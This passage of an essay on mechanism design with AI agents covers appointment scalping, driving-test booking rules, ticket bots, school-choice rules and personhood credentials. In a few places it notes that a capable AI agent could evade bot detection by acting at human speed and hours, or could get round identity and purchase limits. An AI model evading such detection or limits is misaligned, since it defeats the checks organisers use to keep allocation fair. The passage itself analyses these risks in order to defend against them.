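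AI can also look for colluders. Jiajia and colleagues propose measuring how close a group of donors comes to the largest match it could have obtained by rearranging the same donations. Ordinary donors are careless and leave a lot of money unclaimed, whereas colluders can't do so if they want a profit. The measure could therefore catch schemes that nobody has thought of. A patient attacker could respond by leaving some money unclaimed too, but that would make the fraud less profitable.

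Detection is also hard to reconcile with credible neutrality. If the operator publishes the detector, attackers can test their plans against it before the round opens, but if it stays secret, an honest donor whose gift stops counting can't verify that the same rules applied to everyone.

A more radical approach is to stop counting donors. *AI Agents and Public Goods* (Owocki, 2026) describes Deep Funding, which Buterin launched with $250,000. Competing AI models estimate how much credit for a piece of software belongs to each project it depends on, across a network of more than 40,000 links. A human jury checks a random sample of the estimates, and the makers of the models that come closest to the jury's judgement win prizes. Of the initial money, $170,000 was for projects and $80,000 for these prizes.

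Deep Funding is more like a prediction market than quadratic funding, since it rewards accuracy and gives no weight to the number of supporters. A superhuman participant could improve it, at least as long as the jury can recognise good work. But the public no longer chooses what to fund by donating, and applicants can now try to manipulate the algorithm, as Buterin has warned people will do if AI allocates the money.

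## Queues, lotteries and school places

Only one person can use a driving-test appointment or a classroom seat, so when more people want one than can have it, the organiser needs a rule for choosing among them. The common rules reward different advantages. An agent that could take every ticket in a first-come, first-served queue might do no better than anyone else in a lottery.

Suppose 10,000 people want 100 places. If places are first come, first served, a program that reacts faster than any human is certain to get one, while everyone else has about a 1% chance. If the program controls 100 accounts, it can take every place.

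Speed is useless in a lottery, but extra entries help. An agent that enters k times against 10,000 people expects to win

$$100 \times \frac{k}{10{,}000 + k}$$

places. With 10,000 entries it expects half of them, and each person's chance falls from 1% to 0.5%. An agent with a single entry has the same chance as anybody else, however capable it is.

The second-price auction extends easily to many identical items. If 100 tickets are for sale, the 100 highest bidders each get one and pay the highest losing bid. Someone who wants one ticket still does best by bidding what it is worth to her, and extra bids under other names could only raise her price or win tickets she doesn't want. *Increasing Ticketing Allocative Efficiency Using Marginal Price Auction Theory* (2023) proposes this type of auction for event tickets, because first come, first served can leave out people who value a ticket more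 than those who got in early. It would also leave little profit for scalpers, who buy tickets or appointments at the official price and resell them for what people will pay. But a fan with little money would lose to a richer one who cares less about going.

Many cities assign children to schools using matching rules based on each family's ranked list of schools. Under some of these rules, families have an advantage if they know when not to put their favourite school first.

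Organisers often choose first come, first served because it looks simple and fair. *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) reports that when health authorities used it for COVID-19 vaccines, online appointments in some Florida counties disappeared within minutes and callers overwhelmed the call centres. Minnesota switched to a lottery that people could enter at any time over 24 hours, and local reporters described it as fairer and easier.

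Waiting in a physical queue takes time, so the people who stay tend to be those who want the good most or lose the least by waiting. A program can wait in an online queue with almost no sacrifice by its owner, so its place in the queue is no evidence that the owner needs the good.

### Black markets for appointments

In 2014, many Syrian refugees in Beirut were trying to get German visas. The consulate offered free interview appointments online. These disappeared almost as soon as they were posted, yet many of the people who had supposedly booked them never turned up. Scalpers were using software to book the slots and then selling them, for up to $500 at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai.

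The German Foreign Office asked a group of economists for help with scalpers who were reselling its appointments. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) explains how scalpers get round identity checks. A scalper books every slot under invented names. When a customer pays, he cancels one booking and rebooks the slot in her name before anyone else notices that it is free. The slots he fails to sell become no-shows. In China, scalpers resold hospital appointments with particular doctors for up to 50 times the official price.

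Hakimov and colleagues propose that an office that books appointments collect applications for a fixed period, such as a day, and then draw lots if there are more applicants than slots. Cancelled appointments go into the next day's draw. With four slots and five applicants, each applicant has an 80% chance. A scalper who enters a customer's name gives her the same 80%, so she has no reason to pay him. He could submit millions of invented names and win every slot, but he couldn't sell them, because any slot he cancelled would go to a random applicant.

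The draw and the identity check are both necessary. If the office drew lots but never checked names, a scalper could fill the draw with invented applicants and sell the slots he won. If it checked names and stopped scalpers from passing on cancelled slots, but still gave slots to whoever booked first, people would hire scalpers to book in their names from the start.

A scalper could also threaten to flood the draw unless somebody paid him to stop. Hakimov and colleagues show that this can work in theory, but they expect only about one applicant per draw to pay and consider it unrealistic that one sale would cover the scalper's costs. An AI agent might run the business for much less, so this conclusion looks less safe than it did in 2019. A small deposit for each application, refunded when the applicant turns up, would make flooding expensive again.

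To test the proposal, Hakimov and colleagues ran an experiment in Berlin with 240 participants in groups of six. Each group had one scalper and five applicants, of whom either three or all five were active in a given round. There were four slots, each worth between 50 and 100 points to an applicant. A scalper who entered the market paid 150 points for the round, whether or not he sold anything. The table shows the results after participants had some experience of all the conditions.

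| | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average profit | Applicants' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, five applicants | 79% | 22.8 | 37 |
| First come, first served, three applicants | 47% | −20.3 | 55 |
| Draw, five applicants | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 |
| Draw, three applicants | 7.5% | −10.0 | 74 |

(Hakimov and colleagues scaled up the applicants' payoffs in the five-applicant rounds, because at most four of the five could get a slot.)

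Scalping was profitable only when slots were scarce and speed mattered. Even then, scalpers earned less than the theory predicted, partly because applicants turned down about a quarter of the offers that would have left them better off. These applicants may have hoped to get a slot directly, or wanted to punish the scalper.

Scalping improved the allocation in one way, because resale moved slots towards people who would pay more for them, though the scalper kept part of the benefit. When three of the five applicants got slots, the recipients' average rank by how much they valued a slot was 2.41 under first come, first served and 3.03 under the draw, where 1 is the highest value. Perfect sorting would give 2, and pure chance gives 3. In the laboratory, a slot's value was an amount of money, but a refugee who can't find $500 may need the appointment more than someone who can.

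A plain waiting list would also stop scalpers, since they couldn't transfer their places to customers. But it rewards people for joining before they need anything. The wait for a rental flat in Stockholm has reached 20 years, and parents put newborn children on the list. An AI assistant that never forgets to file a form would presumably put its owner on every such list.

### Driving tests in Great Britain

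Learner drivers in Great Britain have faced the same problem on a national scale. The National Audit Office's *Watchdog urges DVSA to address driving test delay backlog* gives the average wait for a test in September 2025 as 22 weeks. DVSA, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, runs the tests. Third parties, often using bots, were booking many of the slots, and some learners paid them up to eight times the official fee, or almost £500 for a £62 weekday test. But the auditors also found that DVSA had failed to recruit enough examiners and was losing others because of uncompetitive pay and safety concerns.

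The booking system suits bots. According to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*, the agency releases one new week of appointments every Monday at 6am, 24 weeks ahead. Earlier slots appear whenever someone cancels or an examiner becomes available. Most test centres have no waiting list, and DVSA doesn't notify anyone, so a learner who wants an earlier date has to keep checking. A simple script can do this all day without the abilities of a modern AI agent.

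DVSA tightened the rules in the spring of 2026. *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* lists the main restrictions:

- Since 31 March, a learner can change a booking twice instead of six times.
- Since 12 May, only the learner can book or manage a test. Previously, instructors could do it too.
- Since 9 June, a learner can move a test only to one of the three nearest centres, which stops resellers from hoarding slots at quiet centres and moving them to busy ones.

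The agency's terms now also forbid bots and any automated searching. DVSA's *New driving test booking rules* reports that the agency had suspended 1,178 driving licence numbers from online booking, along with seven business accounts. The agency did not add identity checks for new bookings. Its *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) explains that learners would declare that they were the person taking the test. The agency does, however, check identity when two learners swap appointments.

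These restrictions make slots harder to transfer, but a cancelled test still goes to whoever finds it first. Hakimov and colleagues would expect this to sustain demand for services that book quickly in the customer's own name, and DVSA has to rely on the law and on detecting unusual behaviour to stop them. A capable agent that searched at human speed and during human hours would be hard to detect. Allocating cancelled slots by lottery would remove the reward for searching, though the draws would have to be frequent because a slot for the next morning must be filled quickly.

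The ban also affects people who were only helping learners. Instructors used to plan lessons around the tests they booked for pupils, and many complained that they could no longer even see which dates were free. DVSA is working on a way for learners who need support to appoint someone to deal with the agency for them.

### What happened to waiting times

DVSA uses two measures of the wait for a driving test. The older one is the number of weeks until at least 10% of a week's appointments are still free. The newer one is the median time between booking a test and taking it. DVSA's *Giving you a clearer picture of driving test waiting times* (2026) explains that the agency added it because many learners pick up cancellations and so wait much less than the older figure suggests. DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) compares both measures before and after the new rules.

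| | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks until 10% of appointments are free | 22.1 | 20.7 |
| Median wait in weeks | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| Share of all appointments still free | 7.7% | 11.8% |

More slots were free, but the typical learner who took a test had waited two weeks longer. DVSA said it had expected the longer wait because it had closed the unofficial ways of finding earlier tests.

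The median wait can rise while the average stays the same. Suppose five learners wait 4, 5, 9, 20 and 22 weeks. The median is 9 and the average is 12. If the waits were shared evenly, so that each learner waited 12 weeks, the median would rise to 12 and the average wouldn't change. The new rules may have had a similar effect by moving early slots from people with apps to others, but the published figures don't show who got the slots.

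They also don't show that the rules made more appointments available. DVSA carried out 197,295 tests in July 2026, its highest monthly total and about 15% more than a year earlier. It had 157 more full-time-equivalent examiners than in July 2025 and was also paying for overtime. The agency's chief executive wrote that the rules were contributing to the improvement but were "not the only cause". The rules applied to the whole country, so no unaffected test centres are available for comparison. A booking rule mainly determines who gets each slot, and can add usable slots only by reducing waste, such as appointments that resellers fail to sell.

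By the autumn both measures looked better. Jervis, in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*, linked the fall in the older measure to the roughly 2.16 million tests taken in the past year. The median wait for tests taken in October was 10.3 weeks. The AA's *Changes to driving test booking system* (2026) welcomed the rules but argued that long waits would continue unless DVSA recruited and kept more examiners. The evidence so far supports that view. The rules may well have made access fairer, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

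### Concert tickets and the BOTS Act

The batch system depends on the office checking who turns up. It is unlikely to work for big concerts and sports events, where checking every name at the gate is too much trouble, according to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021). Without such checks, a scalper could enter a ticket lottery thousands of times and sell any tickets he won.

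In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get round the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order of the queue. It also bans anyone who took part in this, or should have known about it, from selling the tickets. The Act doesn't prohibit ticket-buying software itself, so an AI assistant that buys two tickets for its owner without evading any controls doesn't violate it.

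The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the Act only in 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York. In August 2025 it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it had used thousands of accounts to buy about 380,000 tickets in 14 months. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets per buyer, the complaint describes 49 accounts that bought 273 tickets. That is fewer than six per account, so each purchase looked legitimate on its own. The broker's alleged advantage therefore came at least as much from having many identities as from speed.

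A month later, the commission and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed the limits. If the allegation is true, better bot detection won't help much, because Ticketmaster earns a second set of fees when brokers resell on its site.

### When prices reach those in need

An auction would put the scalpers out of business, but the tickets or appointments might not go to the people who need them most. The economist Martin Weitzman found in 1977 that prices are better than rationing at getting a scarce good to those people when needs differ a lot, and that rationing is better when incomes differ a lot.

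A simple version of his model shows why. Suppose that at price p a person buys

$$x = A - B\lambda p + \varepsilon$$

units. Here ε is how far her need is above or below the average, and λ is how much a dollar matters to her. It averages 1 and is higher for the poor. A and B are the same for everybody. The ideal is to give each person what she would buy if a dollar mattered equally to everyone, so that only need made a difference.

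An equal ration ignores need, so each person's share is wrong by ε. A price takes account of need, but it makes the poor buy too little and the rich too much, so each share is wrong by Bp(λ − 1). The price comes closer to the ideal, measured by the average squared error, if

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) > B^2 p^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\lambda).$$

Suppose a fuel shortage leaves 10 units per household, and households' needs have a standard deviation of 3 units. At the price that balances supply and demand, the average household buys 8 units fewer than it would take for free, so Bp is 8. If λ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error is 4 units under the price and 3 under rationing, so rationing is better. If incomes are more equal and the standard deviation of λ is only 0.25, the error under the price falls to 2 units and the price is better.

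For indivisible goods, such as visa appointments, a lottery replaces the equal ration. It gives a refugee without $500 the same chance as everyone else, but that includes a tourist who could easily wait a month. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving urgent cases more chances in the draw, which can improve on both the price and the plain lottery if the office can verify urgent needs.

If a few owners of very profitable AI agents become rich, a dollar will matter much less to them than to everyone else, which strengthens the case for rationing over prices. But rationing works only if each person gets one share, and this is harder to ensure when fake identities are easy to create. Prices don't have this weakness, because opening more accounts doesn't give a bidder more money to spend.

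### The Boston school-choice rule

Cities don't auction public school places, and children's names are easy to check, so money and false identities shouldn't matter much. Strategic ranking can still matter a great deal, depending on how the city uses families' ranked lists.

From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 children by a rule that economists now call the Boston mechanism. Each school had a priority order, which favoured children who lived nearby or had a sibling there. In the first round, every school considered only the children who had listed it first and admitted them in order of priority until it was full. In the second round, any remaining places went to children who had listed the school second, and so on. A child who missed her first choice could find her second choice already full of children who had listed it first, even if she had higher priority there than any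 of them.

Some parents understood this well. The West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members, advised families to rank either a less popular school first, or a popular one first and a safe one second. Other parents didn't know, or didn't plan for it. Nearly 20% of children had oversubscribed schools as their first two choices, and 27% of them got none of the schools on their lists. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues showed that many unassigned children could have got into a school they had listed if their families had ranked schools differently.

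*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) gives an example with three schools, A, B and C, with one place each, and three children, here called Maya, Noah and Omar. Maya likes B best, then A, then C. Noah likes B best, then C, then A. Omar likes A best, then B, then C. School A gives priority to Noah, then Maya, then Omar. School B gives priority to Omar, then Noah, then Maya.

If everyone is honest under the Boston rule, Noah beats Maya to B, Omar takes A unopposed, and Maya ends up at C, her last choice. Maya can do better by listing A first, because she has priority over Omar there. Omar then loses A. He has the highest priority at B, but Noah already has the place there, so Omar has to go to C.

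Boston replaced this rule with deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Children apply to their first choices, but schools hold places for them only provisionally. A rejected child applies to the next school on her list, which compares her with the children who already hold places there. If she has a higher priority, she replaces one of them, who then applies elsewhere. The places become final when there are no more rejections.

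In the example, B holds Noah and rejects Maya, while A holds Omar. Maya applies to A, which takes her and rejects Omar. Omar applies to B, which takes him and rejects Noah, who goes to C.

| | Maya | Noah | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston rule, all honest | C (last choice) | B (first choice) | A (first choice) |
| Boston rule, Maya lists A first | A (second choice) | B (first choice) | C (last choice) |
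| Deferred acceptance, all honest | A (second choice) | C (second choice) | B (second choice) |

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the children. Listing a favourite school first carries no risk, because a child rejected there keeps her full priority at the next school on her list. Even a superhuman strategist could do no better for a child than to rank the schools in her true order of preference.

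Pathak and Sönmez proved that when some families play strategically and the rest are honest, the Boston rule assigns places as if each school had moved honest children who didn't list it first behind all the strategic ones. If the strategic families settle on the outcome that suits them best, each of them does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. This may be why the leader of the West Zone group testified against changing the rule.

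Honest families don't always lose under the Boston rule. It favours whoever lists a school higher, so one honest child can gain at the expense of another. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, studied large cities where many children have the same priority, and found that many honest and many strategic children can prefer either rule. So the safest argument for deferred acceptance is that a child's place no longer depends on how skilfully her parents rank schools. Boston's own planners made this argument.

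### A third class of mechanism

A better forecaster can improve the price in a prediction market, and an actor with many identities can ruin a vote. Deferred acceptance belongs to a third class, which we can call capability-neutral mechanisms. Extra capability neither improves nor harms the result because the rule doesn't reward skill. Other examples are a lottery with one verified entry per person and majority voting between two options, as long as each voter has only one vote and already knows which option she prefers.

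A capability-neutral mechanism can still favor some families. Under deferred acceptance, children who live near a good school have an advantage, but it comes from priorities that the city has published and can change, and it doesn't grow when a family gets a better AI assistant.

The neutrality also has limits that designers can easily overlook:

- Many cities restrict the number of schools on the form. A family with room for only five has to decide whether to waste a line on a school that will probably reject their child, so strategy matters again.
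- Families can still compete over priorities, for example by renting a flat near a popular school. An AI assistant could work out the cheapest address that qualifies.
- Lotteries often decide between children with equal priority. A child who is registered twice would get two draws, so the city still needs to check identities.
- The rule takes preferences as given. An assistant that has read every inspection report may help a family find a school that suits their child better, which is a real improvement if children differ in what they need. If every assistant recommends the same school, it only makes the competition for that school fiercer.

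AI advice might also prevent mistakes. In laboratory experiments, some people misreport their preferences even under strategy-proof rules, because they don't believe that honesty is safe. A trusted assistant could tell them that they can't gain by misreporting.

### If every family had an assistant

If every family had an AI assistant, the Boston rule might not need to be changed. Haluk Ergin and Sönmez showed in 2006 that when all families are strategic under this rule, no child misses out on a school she prefers to her own while someone with lower priority there gets in. The best such outcome for the children is exactly the one deferred acceptance produces from honest forms. Perfect strategists could therefore reach the same assignment under the Boston rule, but with much more effort.

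AI assistants might also miss the better outcome. Suppose two children each have priority at the school the other prefers. If both list their favourites first, both get them. But if two cautious assistants each list the school where their child has priority, both children get their second choice, and neither could do better by changing only her own list. This would hardly have mattered in Boston. Pathak and Sönmez checked two years of data and found that kindergarten had only one possible result in which no child could do better by changing only her own list. Sixth grade had two, and the choice between them affected two or three of about 3,000 children.

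The larger problem is the period when only some families have a good assistant. Pathak and Sönmez proved that when an honest family becomes strategic, it does at least as well as before, while every family that was already strategic does the same or worse. Families with good assistants therefore have no reason to want others to get them. Families that remain honest have one more strategic child ahead of them at every school they didn't list first. If assistants differ in quality, the gap could last indefinitely. Families may not notice it, just as people in Anthropic's trading experiment hardly noticed which model had bargained for them.

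If everyone had equally fast assistants, first come, first served would become a lottery. If 10,000 learner drivers had such programs watching for 100 cancelled tests, small network delays would decide who got them, and each learner would have a 1% chance. This would overload the booking site and give everyone a reason to pay for a slightly faster program. Traders on stock exchanges already race in this way. A daily draw would remove the advantage of speed in booking appointments, roughly as batch auctions would in trading shares.

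Giving everyone an AI assistant evens out bidding skill in an auction, but poor bidders still have less money to spend. In a lottery that checks identities, the assistant only reminds people to enter, which may still help those who would have missed the deadline.

Many families might also use the same assistant. If one company advised 3,000 families under the Boston rule, it would have to tell some of them to give up on a popular school so that others could get in. It could coordinate their lists very well, and might find a better result than they would have reached alone. But the company would then be assigning the places itself, whatever rule the city had published, by a method parents couldn't inspect.

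## Deciding where AI agents need separate rules

Boston dealt with skilful parents by changing the rule for everyone, so it never had to find out which families were getting expert help. This approach doesn't work for elections, because a voting rule that can't be influenced by extra names also responds little to what voters want. Organisers therefore need to decide when a uniform rule is enough and when AI agents need a separate one. They can settle most cases by asking three questions about the mechanism.

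### The three questions

Whether AI agents need separate rules depends partly on whether a later check against the facts rewards or penalises each participant. In a prediction market, traders who were wrong lose money and, with it, influence over future prices. Nobody compares a ballot or a list of schools with a correct answer. If a mechanism has such a check, keeping a capable agent out will usually make the result less accurate. If it has none, the agent's skill may help only its owner.

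The organiser needs to know which accounts belong to the same actor if using several identities gives an actor more influence than using one, with the same money and skill. In an election, an actor with k identities casts k votes. In a lottery with many entrants, it has almost k times the chance of winning. Under the market scoring rule, splitting a trade between accounts changes nothing.

Is equal treatment part of the mechanism's purpose? A stock exchange can still do its job if one firm places half the orders. An election in which one firm casts half the votes has failed, even if the firm votes wisely. Where equality is part of the purpose, an AI agent with a place of its own reduces everyone else's share, so it should take part only on behalf of a person who hasn't already used theirs. (This assumes that the agent has no claim to a share itself.)

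### Four possible responses

From least to most intrusive, an organiser can:

1. Leave the rules alone and let AI agents take part on the same terms as people.
2. Change a rule for everyone, as a stock exchange would by adopting batch auctions, or a consulate by drawing lots for appointments.
3. Limit each person to one identity, but let that person use an AI delegate.
4. Exclude AI agents, so that a human has to take every action.

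Limiting identities and excluding agents are both separate rules for AI agents, because they let only humans take part in their own right. Exclusion is much harder to enforce, because the organiser has to watch what people do after they register, whereas limiting identities only requires checking them at registration. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dating app that doesn't want verified users to hand their conversations to an AI. The app can look for suspicious signs, such as a user who is active at all hours, but a capable agent could limit its activity to the hours a person would normally be awake.

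The organiser should therefore choose the least intrusive response that protects the mechanism's purpose. The table applies the three questions to seven mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Later check against the facts? | Do k identities raise influence? | Is equal treatment a purpose? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring-rule market | Yes | No | No | Leave the rules alone |
| Stock exchange (mixed) | Partly | No, but they can hide a large trader | Partly: equal access, unequal influence | Change uniform rules |
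| Election | No | Yes, k votes | Yes | One identity per person, and only humans cast ballots |
| Quadratic funding (mixed) | No | Yes, up to k times the money | Partly: numbers count, but so do dollars | One identity per person with an AI delegate, plus uniform limits on matching |
| Lottery | No | Yes, almost k times the chance | Yes | One identity per person with an AI delegate |
| Deferred acceptance (mixed) | No | Only where a draw breaks ties | Yes, under published priorities | Leave the rules alone and keep checking enrolment |
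| Token voting (mixed) | No | No | No | Change uniform rules |

### What the answers imply for each mechanism

Scoring-rule markets are the clearest case where AI agents don't need separate rules. The market pays for accuracy, the sponsor's loss has a fixed limit, and traders gain nothing by opening a second account. A cap on each account's stake, like PredictIt's, would give them a reason to open more accounts, so the operator would have to find out which accounts belong to the same trader.

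On a stock exchange, an investor who holds a share for years finds out whether the company earned what she expected, but a firm that holds it for a millisecond never does, and can profit from speed alone. Batch auctions address speed with a uniform rule, but collusion and shared mistakes are harder to fix that way. Traders could be required to disclose which model they use, as Begin and colleagues suggested for prediction markets. That would be a separate rule for AI agents, but a mild one, since it wouldn't limit what they may do.

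Elections need the one-identity limit, and public elections should also bar AI agents from casting ballots. An agent that submits a ballot can keep a record of it, which its owner can show to a vote buyer. A voter alone in a booth can take the money and vote as she likes, so the buyer can't be sure of getting the vote he paid for. A ban is also unusually easy to enforce at a polling station, because people have to vote there in person. These arguments don't apply to company votes that aren't secret, so an AI delegate that votes an investor's shares is less of a problem.

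Public consultations fall between the two. Adler and colleagues report that bots generated nearly 18 million comments when the US Federal Communications Commission was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017. Officials are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count comments, so a comment that an AI helped to write may still be useful. Limiting each person to one identity would stop bots from flooding the consultation without banning AI help.

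Extra identities are worth more in quadratic funding than in any other mechanism in the table, so the limit is essential there. But it doesn't stop real people's agents from coordinating their donations, so the sponsor also needs a uniform rule that pays less for coordinated giving, such as cluster matching or Buterin's discount for pairs of donors.

A lottery needs only the same limit. Deferred acceptance needs even less, because a city that assigns school places already checks which children live there.

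Token voting is the oddest case, because the answer to all three questions is no. Splitting tokens across extra wallets doesn't add votes, nobody promised holders an equal say, and no later check takes votes away from holders who chose badly. An agent that has made enough money elsewhere can buy control. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, notes that networks such as Steem and TRON elect their operators by token vote, despite a known risk of takeover. In 2020, exchanges voted with tokens that customers had left on deposit, which helped the new owner of the company behind Steem replace the network's elected operators.

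Limiting each person to one identity would not prevent this unless the network also replaced token voting with a different system. A uniform waiting period between acquiring tokens and voting with them would give other holders time to react. Barring people from ruling on disputes they have bet on would also help, but only if the operator could tell which wallets were theirs.

### How personhood credentials work

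The one-identity limit depends on counting people without collecting a file on each of them. Personhood credentials are meant to do this. An issuer, such as a government or a company, gives each eligible person at most one credential.

Issuers have three main ways to check that an applicant is real and hasn't applied before. They can ask for an official document, but about 850 million people have none. They can scan an iris or a fingerprint, which nearly everyone has, but applicants must then trust the device and whoever handles the data. Or they can ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that an applicant exists, but it doesn't reliably show that she hasn't applied before, since a person with two separate circles of friends may be able to obtain two credentials.

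The cryptography comes in when a holder uses her credential. Adler and colleagues leave the exact design open, but a common one gives her phone a secret number, s. When she registers with a service called v, the phone calculates

$$n = H(s, v),$$

where H is a function that is easy to compute and that nobody knows how to reverse. The phone sends n to the service together with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Here the statement is that n comes from the secret in a valid credential.

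If she registers again with the same service, her phone produces the same number n, and the service rejects the registration. For a different service, the phone produces a different number, and nobody can link the two numbers, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. A ticket seller can therefore enforce a limit of one ticket per person without knowing who anyone is.

All this relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography. Adler and colleagues said in 2024 that AI could do neither, but issuers will have to keep testing both assumptions.

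Adler and colleagues prefer several competing issuers, because a single one would have too much power over its users. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but someone who signs up with five issuers has five. This does little harm on a discussion forum, where five accounts are far less trouble than 5,000, but in an election it would give that person five votes. Election organizers therefore have to accept credentials from only one issuer or make the issuers compare their lists, and either choice gives up some of the protection that users get from having several issuers.

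### Theft, rental and exclusion

Someone who steals a credential can act as its owner until it expires or the owner cancels it. Short expiry dates limit the damage. Easy cancellation makes theft less attractive because the thief can't count on keeping the credential. But if cancelling a credential and getting another is too easy, people can use the procedure to collect several.

Rental is harder to prevent than theft because the owner cooperates, as many of Idena's members did with the puppeteers. Regular checks would catch a thief, but they would not catch a renter if the owner is willing to come back for each check.

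Credentials give quadratic funding little protection if people will rent them out. Suppose again that ten honest projects share a $50,000 pool, each with 100 donors who give $10. An attacker rents 100 credentials at an Idena price of $14 each, or $1,400 in all, and gives his own project $100 through each one. He gets the $10,000 back because he owns the project, along with a match of $25,000, half the pool. With Buterin's discount for pairs of donors and M set at $1, the match falls to about $4,900, still well over the rent. The sponsor would also need to cap matches or have people review the projects.

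Excluding legitimate voters can distort a result as badly as fraud. The proposal that passed by 550 votes to 450 would have failed if 101 of its supporters had been unable to get a credential, or if 101 fake votes had been cast against it. Adler and colleagues warn that refugees may struggle to get credentials and that a hostile government could deny them to dissidents. An organiser who counts only the fake accounts a check has stopped will miss the people it has wrongly excluded.

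The issuer might cheat too, for example by issuing credentials to people who don't exist. Outside audits would make this riskier for the issuer, but a voter has no simple way to check for herself.

### Tying agents to people

A person with a credential can also delegate it to an AI agent. Under the verified delegation that Adler and colleagues propose, the agent proves that it acts for a real person without revealing who. If the agent breaks the rules, the service suspends the person's credential, so she can't send another agent. The service can also see when several agents have the same owner. This would expose a buyer on an auction site who used a dozen invented personas to make low offers, hoping to convince the seller that her item was worth little.

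World, a company that identifies people by scanning their irises, launched a tool of this kind, called AgentKit, in March 2026. It lets verified people delegate their identity to agents, as Snow (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, World demonstrated the system by offering 500 hats, limited to one per verified human regardless of how many agents that person ran. The agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. This is a simple case of the one-identity limit with an AI delegate, though people have little reason to cheat for a hat.

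An AI agent's owner can stay anonymous in a lottery, where suspension is a real penalty. In a financial market, an owner who manipulates trading can withdraw the profits, and her victims can't sue her without knowing who she is. Financial markets therefore need a record of the owner's legal identity that a court can open.

Some agents may have no owner to name. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship that causes damage and whose owners are out of reach. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize an agent's funds or shut down its software.

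The comparison with ships is weaker for an agent's software than for its money. A ship can be in only one port at a time, but a court that shuts down one copy of an agent may leave others running abroad. The court could more easily seize a deposit that the agent has to pay before it takes part.

Agents also need a fixed address, so that others can tell which one they are dealing with and whom to hold to account. Xia and colleagues describe an Ethereum standard called ERC-8004, which gives agents public registries for identity, reputation and validation. Other tools let an owner limit an agent's spending or set an expiry date on its permissions. But of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents, only two had reached their final form. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026) reports that the number of agents using ERC-8004 had grown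 from 337 at the start of the year to nearly 130,000, but a registered address doesn't show how many people are behind those agents.

### Deployment in 2026

Most people still have no personhood credential. World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, when Adler and colleagues called it the largest system of its kind. By April 2026 it had about 17.9 million, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The worldwide total is about 0.2% of the world's population, so an organiser who required a World ID today would shut out nearly everyone.

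Businesses are adopting World's proof-of-humanity technology mainly to prevent fraud. In October, World announced that the video service Zoom and financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck would use it. On Zoom, verified participants get a small blue badge (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). The scanner used to verify people encrypts each scan in a way that World says it can't read. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World's new tools for banks also verify AI agents.

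World's Concert Kit, which lets artists reserve tickets for verified humans, is closer to the mechanisms in the table. If enough fans sign up, it could succeed where ticket sellers' per-account limits have failed. Axios also quotes analysts who call the wider programme "problematic on many levels", citing concerns about security and governance. Sam Altman, who co-founded World, also runs OpenAI, whose products add to the demand for proof that somebody is human. Adler and Hitzig were also at OpenAI when they published their paper, but they disclosed the connection and wrote that they weren't endorsing World's system.

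Governments could reach far more people. Every EU country must offer its residents a digital identity wallet by about the end of 2026, and the Council of the EU reports that all are developing one. But the EU's cybersecurity agency found that no country had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026. By April the European Commission doubted that every country would launch on time, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026).

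People won't have to use the wallets. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), explains that residents can keep using identity cards and other methods. This protects people who don't want a wallet or can't manage one, but organisers will have to run a second kind of check alongside the wallet check for years.

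### Do separate rules break neutrality?

A rule that admits only humans passes Buterin's test, even though it sets in advance who may take part. The test forbids favouring specific people, and "human" describes eight billion people, so nobody can use the rule to favour their friends.

Buterin also called it a fallacy to hold that if we can't do something with complete neutrality, we shouldn't do it at all. His example was a blockchain that pays every miner by the same formula and pays its developers nothing. It is fair within each group but neglects work that everyone depends on. An online vote open to any account has a similar problem. It treats all accounts alike, so people with a thousand accounts get far more influence than people with one.

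Even so, he accepted central filtering for unique humans only as a stopgap. For rules that are not perfectly neutral, he suggested safeguards such as time limits and making it easier for people to leave. For example, an identity rule could lapse after three years unless participants renewed it, and they could be free to move to a rival system that used another issuer.

The objection is stronger against the issuer than against the rule. Anyone can see that "one person, one vote" is fair, but few people can tell whether an issuer has created extra credentials. Nusca reports that World's chief product officer told Fortune that everything is open source and open to audit. But Adler and colleagues point out that it is hard to confirm that a company's scanner has no hidden back door, and that publishing its plans doesn't fully solve the problem. Organisers should therefore rely on an issuer only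 where extra identities do serious harm. They would gain nothing from doing so in a scoring-rule market.

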